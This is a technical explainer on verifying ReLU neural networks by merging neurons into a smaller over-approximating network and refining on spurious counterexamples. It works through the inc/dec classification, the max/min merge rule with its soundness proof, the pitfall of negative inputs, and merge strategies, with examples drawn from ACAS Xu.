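# Verifying neural networks by merging neurons and refining on counterexamples

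## The verification question and the idea of a smaller stand-in network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some range. Testing cannot establish this because the range usually contains infinitely many inputs. The computation needed for a proof may grow exponentially with the size of the network, and on large networks it often fails to finish. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) proposes running the proof on a smaller network, made by merging neurons so that its output is never below the original's. Any upper limit proved for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original. If the proof fails for a reason that does not apply to the original, the procedure undoes some of the merging and tries again.

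### ReLU networks and the verification query

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Layer 1 holds the input, layer n holds the output, and the layers between them are the hidden layers. If the column vector Vᵢ holds the values of the neurons in layer i, each hidden layer follows the equation

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, Bᵢ is a vector of constants known as biases, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which acts on each neuron separately. The output layer leaves out the ReLU: Vₙ = Wₙ Vₙ₋₁ + Bₙ. A ReLU is active when it lets a positive number through unchanged, and inactive when it replaces a negative number by zero. Once it is settled which neurons are active, the whole network is an ordinary linear function of its input. The difficulty of verification comes from the switching.

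A small network from the same paper has one input x, two hidden neurons, one output y and no biases. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and the weights out of them are 1 and 2, so

y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

For x = 3 the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3.

A verification query is a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is a network, P is a condition on its input, and Q is a condition on its output that describes the *unwanted* behaviour. The query is satisfiable (SAT) if P(x₀) and Q(N(x₀)) both hold for some input x₀, which the solver returns as a counterexample. If no input allowed by P leads to the unwanted behaviour, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the desired property holds.

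Suppose the output of the small network must never exceed 2.5 while x lies between −1 and 2. Then P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 2 and Q is y > 2.5. The output reaches 2 at both ends of the range and is lower in between, so the answer is UNSAT and the limit is proved. With a stricter limit of 1.5, the answer is SAT, and x = 2 is a counterexample. The annual competition for verification tools uses the same convention. Its specifications define counterexamples, so a tool proves a property by showing that the specification has no solution (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

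### From several outputs to one

Most networks of interest have several outputs, and requirements usually compare them. Neuron merging needs a single number that it can shift in one direction, so the procedure first adds a few neurons to the end of the network. The resulting network has one output y, and the query becomes whether y > c for some constant c.

Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the unwanted behaviour "y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃". They add two ReLU neurons and a sum:

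t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁), t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), z = t₁ + t₂.

The neuron t₁ is positive exactly when y₂ > y₁, and t₂ is positive exactly when y₂ > y₃. Neither can be negative, so they cannot cancel, and z > 0 exactly when at least one of the two comparisons holds. For example, if the outputs are 4, 3 and 1, only the second comparison holds, so t₁ is 0, t₂ is 2 and z is 2.

If the unwanted behaviour requires both comparisons to hold at once, the smaller of t₁ and t₂ must be positive. One more ReLU computes this minimum, since t₁ − ReLU(t₁ − t₂) equals t₂ when t₁ is larger and t₁ otherwise. These additions are tiny compared with the network. The input condition P doesn't need to be encoded this way as long as it is a list of linear inequalities.

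### What a solver does with the query

Elboher and colleagues' tool, which later papers call CEGAR-NN, sends its queries to Marabou, an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. SMT solvers decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Marabou began as a reimplementation of the procedure for ReLU networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Reluplex*.

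The encoding gives each hidden neuron two variables, a for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and b for the value that leaves it. The weighted sums become linear equations, and P and Q become linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, handles these well. Each neuron also adds the constraint b = max(0, a), which is not linear. The solver can remove it by a case split, assuming in one branch that the neuron is inactive (a ≤ 0 and b = 0) and in the other that it is active (a ≥ 0 and b = a). The constraint is linear in both branches.

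Further splits inside each branch produce a search tree. The query is SAT if any branch contains a solution, and UNSAT only if every branch leads to a contradiction. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so each additional neuron can double the work. The standard benchmark networks have 300 hidden neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations.

In the small network, a solver can settle the query with limit 2.5 by splitting on the first neuron alone, which gives two branches instead of four combinations of neuron states. If the first neuron is active, then x ≥ 0. The second neuron receives −x, which cannot be positive, so its output is zero and the solver does not need to split on it. The network's output is then y = x, which is at most 2 and contradicts y > 2.5. If the first neuron is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and it contributes nothing, so the output is y = −2x, which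 is also at most 2.

With this kind of deduction, known as bound tightening, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix all the others. Reluplex also puts off splitting by letting a ReLU constraint be temporarily violated and then adjusting the variables to repair it. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times, so some satisfiable queries need no splits. On the hardest property they checked across the whole benchmark family, Reluplex still made about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks it finished, and it timed out on the other four. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below 300.

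Marabou has since replaced this procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that recomputes bounds layer by layer at each new point in the search tree. It then tries to minimise a measure of how badly the current values violate the ReLU constraints, and splits on the neuron with the largest estimated effect on that measure. Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and did not take part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds on graphics processors and also divides hard queries into branches.

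Theory supports the focus on the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also concluded that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays under a fixed bound. A solver can then try every pattern of active and inactive neurons, and each pattern leaves only a linear program. Making a network shallower therefore doesn't remove the worst-case hardness, but removing neurons reduces the number of possible patterns, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The worst case is only a rough guide to how hard a particular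 query is, because a small network with poor bounds can need more splits than a larger one with tight bounds.

### Abstraction and refinement before neural networks

The idea of proving something about a simplified model and adding detail only where the proof fails comes from model checking, the automatic verification of programs and hardware designs. These programs and designs can have too many states for a checker to explore. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues presented an automatic method, now usually called CEGAR, that groups states together and checks the smaller model. They credited Robert Kurshan's earlier "localization reduction" with introducing the use of counterexamples for refinement.

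In their traffic-light example, the light cycles through red, green and yellow, and the property to prove is that it always eventually returns to red. If the simplified model merges green and yellow into one state, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from "go" to itself, so the model allows the light to stay on "go" for ever. The real light cannot do that, so the violation is a spurious counterexample caused by the merging. Splitting the merged state again removes it.

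The method took three refinements to find a subtle error in a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches. Two existing model checkers could not handle the design. Clarke and colleagues also proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given spurious counterexample is NP-hard, so they used a quicker rule that finds a good enough refinement.

Pulina and Tacchella applied the idea to neural networks in 2010, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, in place of the ReLU. They covered the curve with boxes of width p. Since the curve's slope is never more than 1/4, it rises by at most p/4 across a box, which gives safe upper and lower limits. When the solver returned a spurious counterexample, their tool narrowed all the boxes. They called the scheme "counterexample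 triggered" instead of "counterexample guided" because the counterexample did not determine which boxes to narrow.

Their test network predicted the position of a robot arm and had three hidden neurons. They proved that its output stays between −0.575 and 0.575 metres, a wider range than the ±0.35 they wanted. Greater precision made the solver much slower. One easy check took 0.13 seconds at p = 0.5, about 30 seconds at p = 0.05 and some 27 hours at p = 0.005, which is a strong reason to start with a coarse approximation. According to Katz and colleagues, this line of work could handle networks with up to 20 hidden neurons, while Elboher and colleagues put the limit at a few dozen neurons. The boxes simplified each neuron's activation function but kept every neuron, whereas merging reduces the number of neurons.

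### The one-way guarantee and the loop

Write N̄ for the abstract network, the smaller one that merging produces. It must be an over-approximation of N:

N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every allowed input x.

If the solver returns UNSAT for ⟨N̄, P, y > c⟩, then N̄(x) ≤ c for every allowed x. Hence N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c, so the original query is also UNSAT.

A SAT answer does not carry over in this way, because it supplies an input x₀ with N̄(x₀) > c, but N(x₀) may be above or below c. Suppose that N(x₀) = 3 and N̄(x₀) = 5. This difference does not matter at x₀ if the limit to be proved is 10, but if the limit is 4, x₀ violates it in the abstract network and not in the original. Checking whether x₀ is a counterexample for the original network takes a single evaluation of that network and no search. The competition's organisers also check every reported counterexample by running its input through the original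 network, and they ignore any output the tool claimed for it.

The whole procedure is a loop of five steps:

1. Merge neurons of N to build a small over-approximation N̄.
2. Give the query ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ to the solver.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, stop and report UNSAT for the original.
4. If the answer is SAT, run the counterexample x₀ through N. If it violates the property there as well, stop and report SAT.
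5. Otherwise x₀ is spurious. Refine N̄ by splitting some of its merged neurons, and return to step 2.

All the merging happens in step 1, so the network can only grow afterwards. After finitely many refinements, N̄ is the original network again, and no counterexample can then be spurious. The loop therefore always ends with a correct answer, provided that the solver is correct and always finishes. However, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, warn that with badly chosen merges and splits, the series of queries can take longer than the original query alone.

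### ACAS Xu and robustness queries

Most tests of the method use ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers explored replacing the table with neural networks. The prototype that Katz and colleagues verified consists of 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

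Every network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The six hidden layers contain 300 ReLU neurons in total, and the inputs and outputs bring the count to 310. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the network advises the option with the lowest score. A typical requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions. The networks are still a regular competition benchmark, with 186 query instances in 2026, but they are small by current standards. Ladner and colleagues list them at 13,000 parameters each, compared with 138 million for the largest image classifier in the same competition.

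Writing requirements of that sort takes an expert on aircraft, but robustness queries need no such expertise and make sense for almost any classifier. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same answer for every input x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, meaning that no coordinate of x differs from that of x₀ by more than δ. These inputs form a box around x₀, and the query is whether any of them changes the answer. A larger δ makes the claim stronger and usually harder to prove. At one point that Katz and colleagues tested, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

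In the paper that introduced neuron merging, Elboher and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and chose 20 points for each of the 45 networks, giving 900 queries. Each query is whether yⱼ ≤ yᵢ anywhere in the box, where yᵢ is the output with the lowest, winning score at x₀ and yⱼ is the output with the second lowest. Apart from ties, this is the single-output question y > 0 with y = yᵢ − yⱼ. They picked points where the winner was far ahead, so most answers should be UNSAT, which an over-approximation can prove without refinement. An UNSAT answer rules out only a switch to the runner-up. Full local robustness would require the same proof for the other three advisories.

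## Which neurons may be merged, and by what rule

Merging arbitrary neurons can lower a network's output, which breaks the one-way guarantee. For example, the network y = R(2x) − R(x), where R is the ReLU, equals x when x lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one neuron replaces both, with the larger of the two incoming weights (2) and the sum of the two outgoing weights (1 − 1 = 0). The new network outputs 0 everywhere, which is too low for every positive x in this range. Raising the first neuron's value raises the output and raising the second's lowers it, so raising both can move the output either way. The procedure therefore sorts the hidden neurons by whether raising their values raises or lowers the output, and merges only neurons that move it in the same direction.

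### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

A hidden neuron is inc if raising its value never lowers the network's output, and dec if lowering its value never lowers the output. This must hold for any fixed values of the other neurons in its layer, so the definition depends only on the part of the network after the neuron. Elboher and colleagues require a strict increase in the output, but a ReLU network cannot guarantee one, since a later neuron may be inactive and output zero both before and after the change. The weaker definition is enough for everything that follows.

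Most neurons in a trained network are neither inc nor dec, because they help the output along one path and hurt it along another. The remedy is to copy the neuron and divide its outgoing connections between the copies. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, do this in a single backward pass for their tool NARv, a later rival of CEGAR-NN. The pass starts at the output neuron, which is inc by definition, and moves back one layer at a time. When it reaches a neuron v, every neuron q in the next layer already has a class. Write s(q) = 1 if q is inc and s(q) = −1 if q is dec. The pass replaces v by an inc copy vᴵ and a dec copy vᴰ, which both keep the bias and all the incoming weights of v. The outgoing weights are

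w(vᴵ, q) = w(v, q) if w(v, q)·s(q) > 0, and 0 otherwise;

w(vᴰ, q) = w(v, q) if w(v, q)·s(q) < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The inc copy keeps the positive weights into inc neurons and the negative weights into dec neurons. The dec copy keeps the positive weights into dec neurons and the negative weights into inc neurons.

In an example from the same paper, a neuron with bias −1 has three outgoing weights: 2 into an inc neuron, 4 into a dec neuron and −1 into another inc neuron. Its inc copy keeps the weight 2, its dec copy keeps the weights 4 and −1, and both keep the bias. Lowering the dec copy's value lowers a dec neuron through the weight 4 and raises an inc neuron through the weight −1, and neither change can lower the output.

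Copying a neuron v doesn't change the network's function. Both copies compute the same value as v, and each non-zero outgoing weight of v goes to exactly one copy, so every neuron in the next layer receives the same sum as before. A copy with no outgoing weights has no effect, so the tool can drop it.

The labels are correct by induction from the output backwards. Suppose they are correct in the layer after v, and vᴵ increases while the rest of its layer stays fixed. The weights from vᴵ are zero or positive into inc neurons and zero or negative into dec neurons. Because the ReLU never decreases when its argument grows, no inc neuron's value falls and no dec neuron's value rises. Since the labels in the next layer are correct, making these changes one neuron at a time never lowers the output, so vᴵ is inc. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that vᴰ is dec.

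The number of hidden neurons at most doubles, because each original neuron yields at most two copies, however many copies the next layer has. Each weight between two hidden layers appears twice in the new network.

### Two classes or four

CEGAR-NN prepares the network in two steps. It first splits each neuron by the sign of its outgoing weights alone, into a pos copy with the positive weights and a neg copy with the negative ones. Raising a pos neuron moves all its successors up or leaves them where they are, so the second step only has to separate the successors that ought to rise from those that ought to fall. It splits each pos or neg neuron again, into one copy connected only to inc neurons and one connected only to dec neurons. A neuron can end up as four copies, one for each kind of outgoing weight:

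| Outgoing weights kept | Class in CEGAR-NN | Class in NARv |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, into inc neurons | pos and inc | inc |
| Negative, into dec neurons | neg and inc | inc |
| Positive, into dec neurons | pos and dec | dec |
| Negative, into inc neurons | neg and dec | dec |

The neuron with outgoing weights 2, 4 and −1 needs three copies under this scheme, because the 4 and the −1 can no longer share a dec copy.

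Two classes, inc and dec, are enough. The pos and neg copies of an inc neuron have the same incoming weights and bias, so they always hold the same value, and their outgoing weights lead to different neurons. Joining them back into one neuron therefore doesn't change what the network computes. The same is true of the two dec copies. NARv's prepared network is CEGAR-NN's with these pairs rejoined, at no loss of accuracy. Merging a pos neuron with a *different* neg neuron does lose accuracy, as any merge can, but it is sound as long as both are inc or both are dec, because the proof below doesn't depend on whether a neuron is pos or neg.

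For an ACAS Xu network, the four-way split turns 300 hidden neurons into as many as 1,200, and the two-way split turns them into at most 600. Merging must then remove up to 900 neurons in the first case and 300 in the second just to get back to the original size. Liu and colleagues consider the quadrupling one of the main reasons CEGAR-NN produced larger networks than NARv in their tests.

The extra classes do make the coarsest abstraction less coarse. Merging to saturation leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer with four classes and at most two with two classes. On ACAS Xu, that means at most 24 or 12 hidden neurons in total. The last hidden layer is the same under both schemes when the network has a single output neuron, because every pos neuron is then inc and every neg neuron is dec. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022)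 extends CEGAR-NN and keeps the four classes. A tool with two classes can get the same finer abstraction by merging less, so this benefit hardly justifies the larger starting network.

### The merge rule

Let v₁, …, vₘ be neurons in the same hidden layer and of the same class, and let t be the abstract neuron that replaces them. For every neuron p in the preceding layer, the weights and bias of an inc neuron t are

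w̄(p, t) = max(w(p, v₁), …, w(p, vₘ)), b̄(t) = max(b(v₁), …, b(vₘ)).

For a dec neuron, the minimum takes the place of the maximum in both formulas. The outgoing weight to each neuron q in the next layer is, for both classes, the sum

w̄(t, q) = w(v₁, q) + … + w(vₘ, q).

The maximum makes a merged inc neuron at least as large as every neuron it replaces, and the minimum makes a merged dec neuron no larger than any neuron it replaces. The sum is needed because t replaces the combined contribution of all m neurons.

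Elboher and colleagues set all biases to zero to simplify the presentation, but Liu and colleagues give the rule for biases. A bias acts like an incoming weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1, so the same maximum or minimum applies. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, two inc neurons have biases 1 and 2, weights 1 and 4 from the first input, and outgoing weights 2 and 1. The merged neuron has bias 2, weight 4 from the first input, and outgoing weight 3. For the input (1, 1), merging raises the output from 5 to 15.

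A jump that large is possible because the rule treats each incoming connection separately. The merged neuron may take one weight from v₁ and another from v₂, and so respond more strongly than either did. The strategy for choosing neurons that keep the loss of precision small, and for deciding when to replace a neuron with a constant instead, does not affect soundness.

An example for the dec class is the network y = 10 − R(2x₁ + x₂) − R(x₁ + 3x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Both hidden neurons have outgoing weight −1, so both are dec. The merged neuron takes the minimum of the incoming weights, which is 1 for each input, and the sum of the outgoing weights, which is −2. The merged network is therefore y = 10 − 2R(x₁ + x₂). For the input (1, 1), the original network outputs 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 and the merged network outputs 6. For (1, 0), the original outputs 7 and the merged network outputs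 8.

### Why the output cannot fall

Elboher and colleagues omit the proof of this step for lack of space, and Liu and colleagues support the corresponding lemma with an informal argument. The full proof is short and assumes only that the values entering the merged neurons are not negative.

Fix an allowed input x. Let uₚ be the value of neuron p in the preceding layer, with uₚ ≥ 0 for every p. The weighted sum that enters the original neuron vₖ is

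aₖ = Σₚ w(p, vₖ)·uₚ + b(vₖ).

Suppose first that v₁, …, vₘ are inc. The weighted sum that enters the merged neuron t is

ā = Σₚ w̄(p, t)·uₚ + b̄(t),

where each w̄(p, t) and b̄(t) is the maximum defined above. Compare ā with aₖ term by term. The weight w̄(p, t) is at least w(p, vₖ), and multiplying both by a number uₚ that is not negative keeps the inequality. The bias b̄(t) is at least b(vₖ). Hence ā ≥ aₖ for every k, and since the ReLU never decreases, R(ā) ≥ R(aₖ). The merged neuron is at least as large as each neuron it replaces.

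Now look at the next layer. The merged neuron contributes w̄(t, q)·R(ā) to the weighted sum of neuron q, and by the rule for outgoing weights this equals

w(v₁, q)·R(ā) + … + w(vₘ, q)·R(ā).

That is what q would receive in the original network if every vₖ had the value R(ā) instead of R(aₖ). Merging therefore has the same effect on the output as raising each of the m original neurons to R(ā).

We raise the neurons' values one at a time, the first from R(a₁) to R(ā), the second from R(a₂) to R(ā), and so on. Each neuron is inc regardless of the other neurons' values in its layer, so no step lowers the output. The output starts at N(x) and is N̄(x) after m steps, so N(x) ≤ N̄(x).

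If v₁, …, vₘ are dec, the merged weight is the minimum, so each w̄(p, t)·uₚ is at most w(p, vₖ)·uₚ. Hence ā ≤ aₖ and R(ā) ≤ R(aₖ) for every k. Merging amounts to lowering each original neuron to R(ā), and lowering a dec neuron never lowers the output, so again N(x) ≤ N̄(x).

Merging repeatedly requires that each merge preserve the inc and dec labels, and it does. An inc neuron p in the preceding layer has no negative weights into inc neurons and no positive weights into dec neurons. The maximum of nonnegative weights is nonnegative, and the minimum of nonpositive weights is nonpositive, so p is still inc after a merge in the next layer. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers a dec neuron p. The outgoing weights of the merged neuron t are sums of numbers that do not differ in sign, so t belongs to the same class as the neurons it replaced. Since t is itself a ReLU, its outputs are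 also nonnegative.

The same argument therefore applies to the merged network, so a chain of merges gives N(x) ≤ N₁(x) ≤ N₂(x) ≤ …. Within a layer, only the final grouping matters, since the maximum of a maximum is the maximum of the whole group. Across layers, the order of merges can change the resulting network, which matters when undoing merges, but every resulting network is an over-approximation.

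### Merging three neurons into one

Consider the network

N(x₁, x₂) = R(x₁ − 2x₂) + R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The incoming weights are those of Elboher and colleagues' own illustration, and each outgoing weight is 1. All three neurons are inc because their outgoing weights are positive. Each weighted sum grows with x₁ and shrinks with x₂, so the output is largest at (1, 0), where it is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

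Merging all three neurons takes three small calculations. The weights from x₁ are 1, 4 and 2, with maximum 4. The weights from x₂ are −2, −1 and −3, with maximum −1. The outgoing weights add up to 3. The abstract network is

N̄(x₁, x₂) = 3R(4x₁ − x₂),

and its maximum, again at (1, 0), is 12. Merging the first two neurons and then adding the third leads to the same network, by way of 2R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂).

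| Input (x₁, x₂) | Values of the three neurons | N | N̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 4, 2 | 7 | 12 |

The second neuron has the largest weight on both inputs, so the abstract network counts it three times. A solver then has to handle one ReLU instead of three, and two patterns of active and inactive neurons instead of eight.

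The abstract network is enough to prove any limit of 12 or more. With a limit of 10, the input (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample, since N̄ outputs 12 there and N only 7. With a limit of 6, the same input is a real counterexample, since 7 also exceeds the limit. Any limit of at least 7 but less than 12 holds for the original network but cannot be proved with this abstraction.

### Inputs that can be negative

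The proof used the assumption uₚ ≥ 0 at one point, where it multiplied an inequality between weights by uₚ. If uₚ is negative, the multiplication reverses the inequality, so the largest weight gives the smallest product and the merged neuron can fall below the neurons it was meant to dominate.

After a ReLU layer the assumption always holds. The first hidden layer, however, receives the network's inputs, which may have either sign. Take

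N(x) = R(−x) + R(−2x)

with x between −1 and 1. Both neurons are inc. The larger incoming weight is −1, so merging gives 2R(−x). At x = −1 the original outputs 1 + 2 = 3, but the merged network outputs only 2, which is also its maximum over the whole range. Suppose the output must never exceed 2.5. A solver would correctly return UNSAT for the merged network, and the procedure would then report that the original is safe, although x = −1 violates the limit. Nothing later would catch the mistake, because an UNSAT answer ends the loop at once.

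The repair is to measure each input from the bottom of its range. If P guarantees that input p is at least lₚ, define x′ₚ = xₚ − lₚ, which is never negative, and change the bias of each neuron v in the first hidden layer to

b′(v) = b(v) + Σₚ w(p, v)·lₚ.

Each weighted sum is the same as before, so the network computes the same function, and P only has to be shifted to match. In the example, x′ = x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and the network becomes R(1 − x′) + R(2 − 2x′). The larger weight is −1 and the larger bias is 2, so the merged network is 2R(2 − x′). At x = −1, where x′ = 0, it outputs 4, which is more than the original network's 3.

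The shift should be no larger than necessary. With x′ = x + 10, the merged network would be 2R(20 − x′), which is also sound but outputs 22 at x = −1. The bias b′(v) is the neuron's weighted sum when every input is at its lower limit, so the rule's comparison of the neurons is exact at that point and becomes less accurate only as the inputs move away from it.

For this reason, the shift can help even when the inputs are already positive. For example, R(x) + R(3 − x) always equals 3 for x between 1 and 2. Merging directly gives 2R(x + 3), with maximum 10, while merging after the shift x′ = x − 1 gives 2R(x′ + 2), with maximum 6. The shift works well for robustness queries because their input boxes are narrow and have known lower limits.

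The same problem can arise at the other end of the network, where the preparation adds neurons such as t₁ = R(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = R(y₂ − y₃) to turn several outputs into one. The scores y₁, y₂ and y₃ have not passed through a ReLU, so they may be negative. Merging t₁ and t₂ keeps the larger weight from each score, which is 0 for y₁ and y₃, so the result is 2R(y₂). For the scores −3, −1 and −3, t₁ + t₂ is 4, but 2R(y₂) is 0. One solution is to compute y₂ − y₁ and y₂ − y₃ directly from the last hidden layer, whose values are never negative. It is even simpler to leave t₁, t₂ and similar neurons unmerged, since there are so few of them.

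Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, found a related condition for a different kind of merging, in which the merged neuron keeps an interval of weights instead of the largest or smallest weight. They proved that this method is sound for continuous activation functions that are never negative. They also proved that for any activation function that takes both positive and negative values, the method is unsound for some network and some choice of merges.

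Their example uses the leaky ReLU, which halves negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Two hidden neurons have the values 1 and −0.5, and the three outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. None of the weights leading to the outputs is negative, so once a single neuron replaces the two, the outputs cannot have opposite signs. No choice of weights from the intervals can therefore reproduce the original outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur's remedy is also a shift. Given a lower bound C on the activations, they add |C| to each one and compensate with at most one extra neuron per layer.

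The condition for interval weights applies to the values of the merged neurons, while the condition for the maximum and minimum rule applies to the values that enter them. This is why the maximum and minimum rule is sensitive to negative network inputs and interval weights are not. The rule also needs care with other activation functions. Liu and colleagues suggest their approach could handle any monotonic activation function, such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, though they tested neither. The sigmoid is always positive, so the proof above carries over unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent ranges from −1 to 1, so every layer that follows it would need the shift.

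### The first hidden layer in the published tools

The ACAS Xu networks take normalised sensor readings, which can be negative. Angles to the left and right of the aircraft, for instance, have opposite signs. Negative inputs are less of a problem in image benchmarks because pixel values usually start at zero, but a robustness box around a black pixel still extends below zero unless the query clips it at zero.

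Elboher and colleagues mention the non-negativity condition only in the caption of their three-neuron figure, where they note that x₁ and x₂ are non-negative because they are outputs of ReLU neurons. Their general rule allows merging in any hidden layer, and they count at most four neurons in each hidden layer after merging to saturation, with no exception for the first.

Liu and colleagues state their lemma for every input, without the condition, and illustrate it with two neurons that receive the network's inputs directly. The lemma is false in that form, and R(−x) + R(−2x) is a counterexample. Cohen and colleagues also merge two neurons directly behind the input. The inequality holds in their example because the input lies between 20 and 21 and both incoming weights are positive. It would also hold for negative inputs, because both neurons would be inactive.

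The papers and the guide that accompanies the *NARv* code do not establish whether either tool shifts its inputs, leaves the first hidden layer unmerged, or does neither. The guide explains how to build and run the code and does not mention the first hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues took their merging code from the public release of the 2022 work on residual reasoning by Elboher, Cohen and Katz, so any safeguard or flaw in that code would carry over to their tool.

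If a tool does neither, its SAT answers are still reliable, because it checks them on the original network. Its UNSAT answers would be unproven whenever it had merged neurons in the first hidden layer and some input could be negative. They could still be correct, because the merged network may well lie above the original anyway. Elboher and colleagues also ran unmodified Marabou on their queries, so comparing the two programs' answers would be an easy test on the queries that both finished.

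Leaving the first hidden layer unmerged is the easiest safeguard to add, and it needs no bounds on the inputs. The backward pass can then stop one layer earlier, because neurons that will never merge need no labels. On ACAS Xu, this keeps 50 neurons unmerged. With four classes, merging the other five layers to saturation leaves at most 70 hidden neurons, compared with at most 24 if the first layer is merged too. The input shift adds no neurons and requires only a lower bound for each input, which a robustness query already supplies.

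## Choosing what to merge and how far to go

The merge rule does not specify which neurons of a class to merge or when to stop. A very small abstract network is quick to verify but may produce many spurious counterexamples, while a large one may be no easier to verify than the original. Elboher and colleagues proposed two strategies, merging to saturation and indicator-guided merging. Liu and colleagues added a value-guided strategy that can also replace a neuron with a constant.

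### Merging to saturation

The simplest strategy merges neurons until no two in a layer share a class. It needs no scores and no stopping rule, and in CEGAR-NN it leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. No other sequence of merges gives a smaller network, but the result may be so coarse that the loop needs many refinements. In the three-neuron example

N(x₁, x₂) = R(x₁ − 2x₂) + R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂),

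with both inputs between 0 and 1, saturation gives 3R(4x₁ − x₂), which raises the maximum from 7 to 12.

The order of the layers still matters. Suppose two inc neurons v₁ and v₂ feed two inc neurons q₁ and q₂. The weights from v₁ to q₁ and from v₂ to q₂ are 1, and the other two are 0. Merging v₁ and v₂ first adds their outgoing weights, so the merged neuron has a weight of 1 into each of q₁ and q₂. Merging q₁ and q₂ then keeps the larger weight, which is 1. In the opposite order, v₁ and v₂ each get a weight of 1 into the merged q neuron, and merging them gives a weight of 2. The maximum of several sums is never more than the sum of the maxima, so working from the input towards the output is always at least as accurate as working backwards. Elboher and colleagues don't specify an order in their description of saturation.

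### Indicator-guided merging

The second strategy merges similar neurons first and uses a few sample inputs, the indicators, to judge when the network has become too coarse:

1. Choose a finite set X of inputs that P allows, either at random or so that they cover the input range well.
2. For every pair of neurons vⱼ and vₖ in the same layer and class, compute the largest difference between their incoming weights, D(vⱼ, vₖ) = maxₚ |w(p, vⱼ) − w(p, vₖ)|.
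3. Merge the pair with the smallest D in the whole network.
4. Evaluate the new network on every input in X. Stop if one of them violates the property or if no pair is left to merge. Otherwise return to step 2.

Merging replaces two incoming weights by the larger or the smaller of them, so D is the most by which any single weight changes. The three-neuron example has three possible first merges:

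| Neurons merged | D | Abstract network | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2R(4x₁ − x₂) + R(2x₁ − 3x₂) | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | R(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2R(4x₁ − x₂) | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2R(2x₁ − 2x₂) + R(4x₁ − x₂) | 8 |

The rule picks neurons 1 and 3, which is the best choice here. All three abstract networks have two hidden neurons, but only this one lets us prove a limit of 8.

But the rule leaves out outgoing weights, which can reverse the ranking. If neuron 1 had an outgoing weight of 5 and the other two kept their weight of 1, the original maximum would be 11. Merging neurons 1 and 3 would raise it to 16, because the error in neuron 1 is multiplied by five. Merging neurons 2 and 3 would raise it only to 13, but D would still rank neurons 1 and 3 as the better pair to merge.

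A prepared ACAS Xu network has at most 50 neurons of each class in a layer, which makes up to 29,400 pairs to compare at the start. Elboher and colleagues found that comparing all the pairs after every merge took negligible time next to the solver's running time. For larger networks, they suggest scoring only a sample of the pairs, which is just as sound.

How well the stopping rule works depends on the sample inputs. Suppose the limit in the example is 10. After the first merge the maximum is 8, so the property still holds, but the next merge gives 3R(4x₁ − x₂), which exceeds 10 in a region near the corner (1, 0) that covers 1/18 of the input square. Ten random points would all miss this region about 56% of the time, and the procedure would then give the solver a network that cannot be used to prove the limit.

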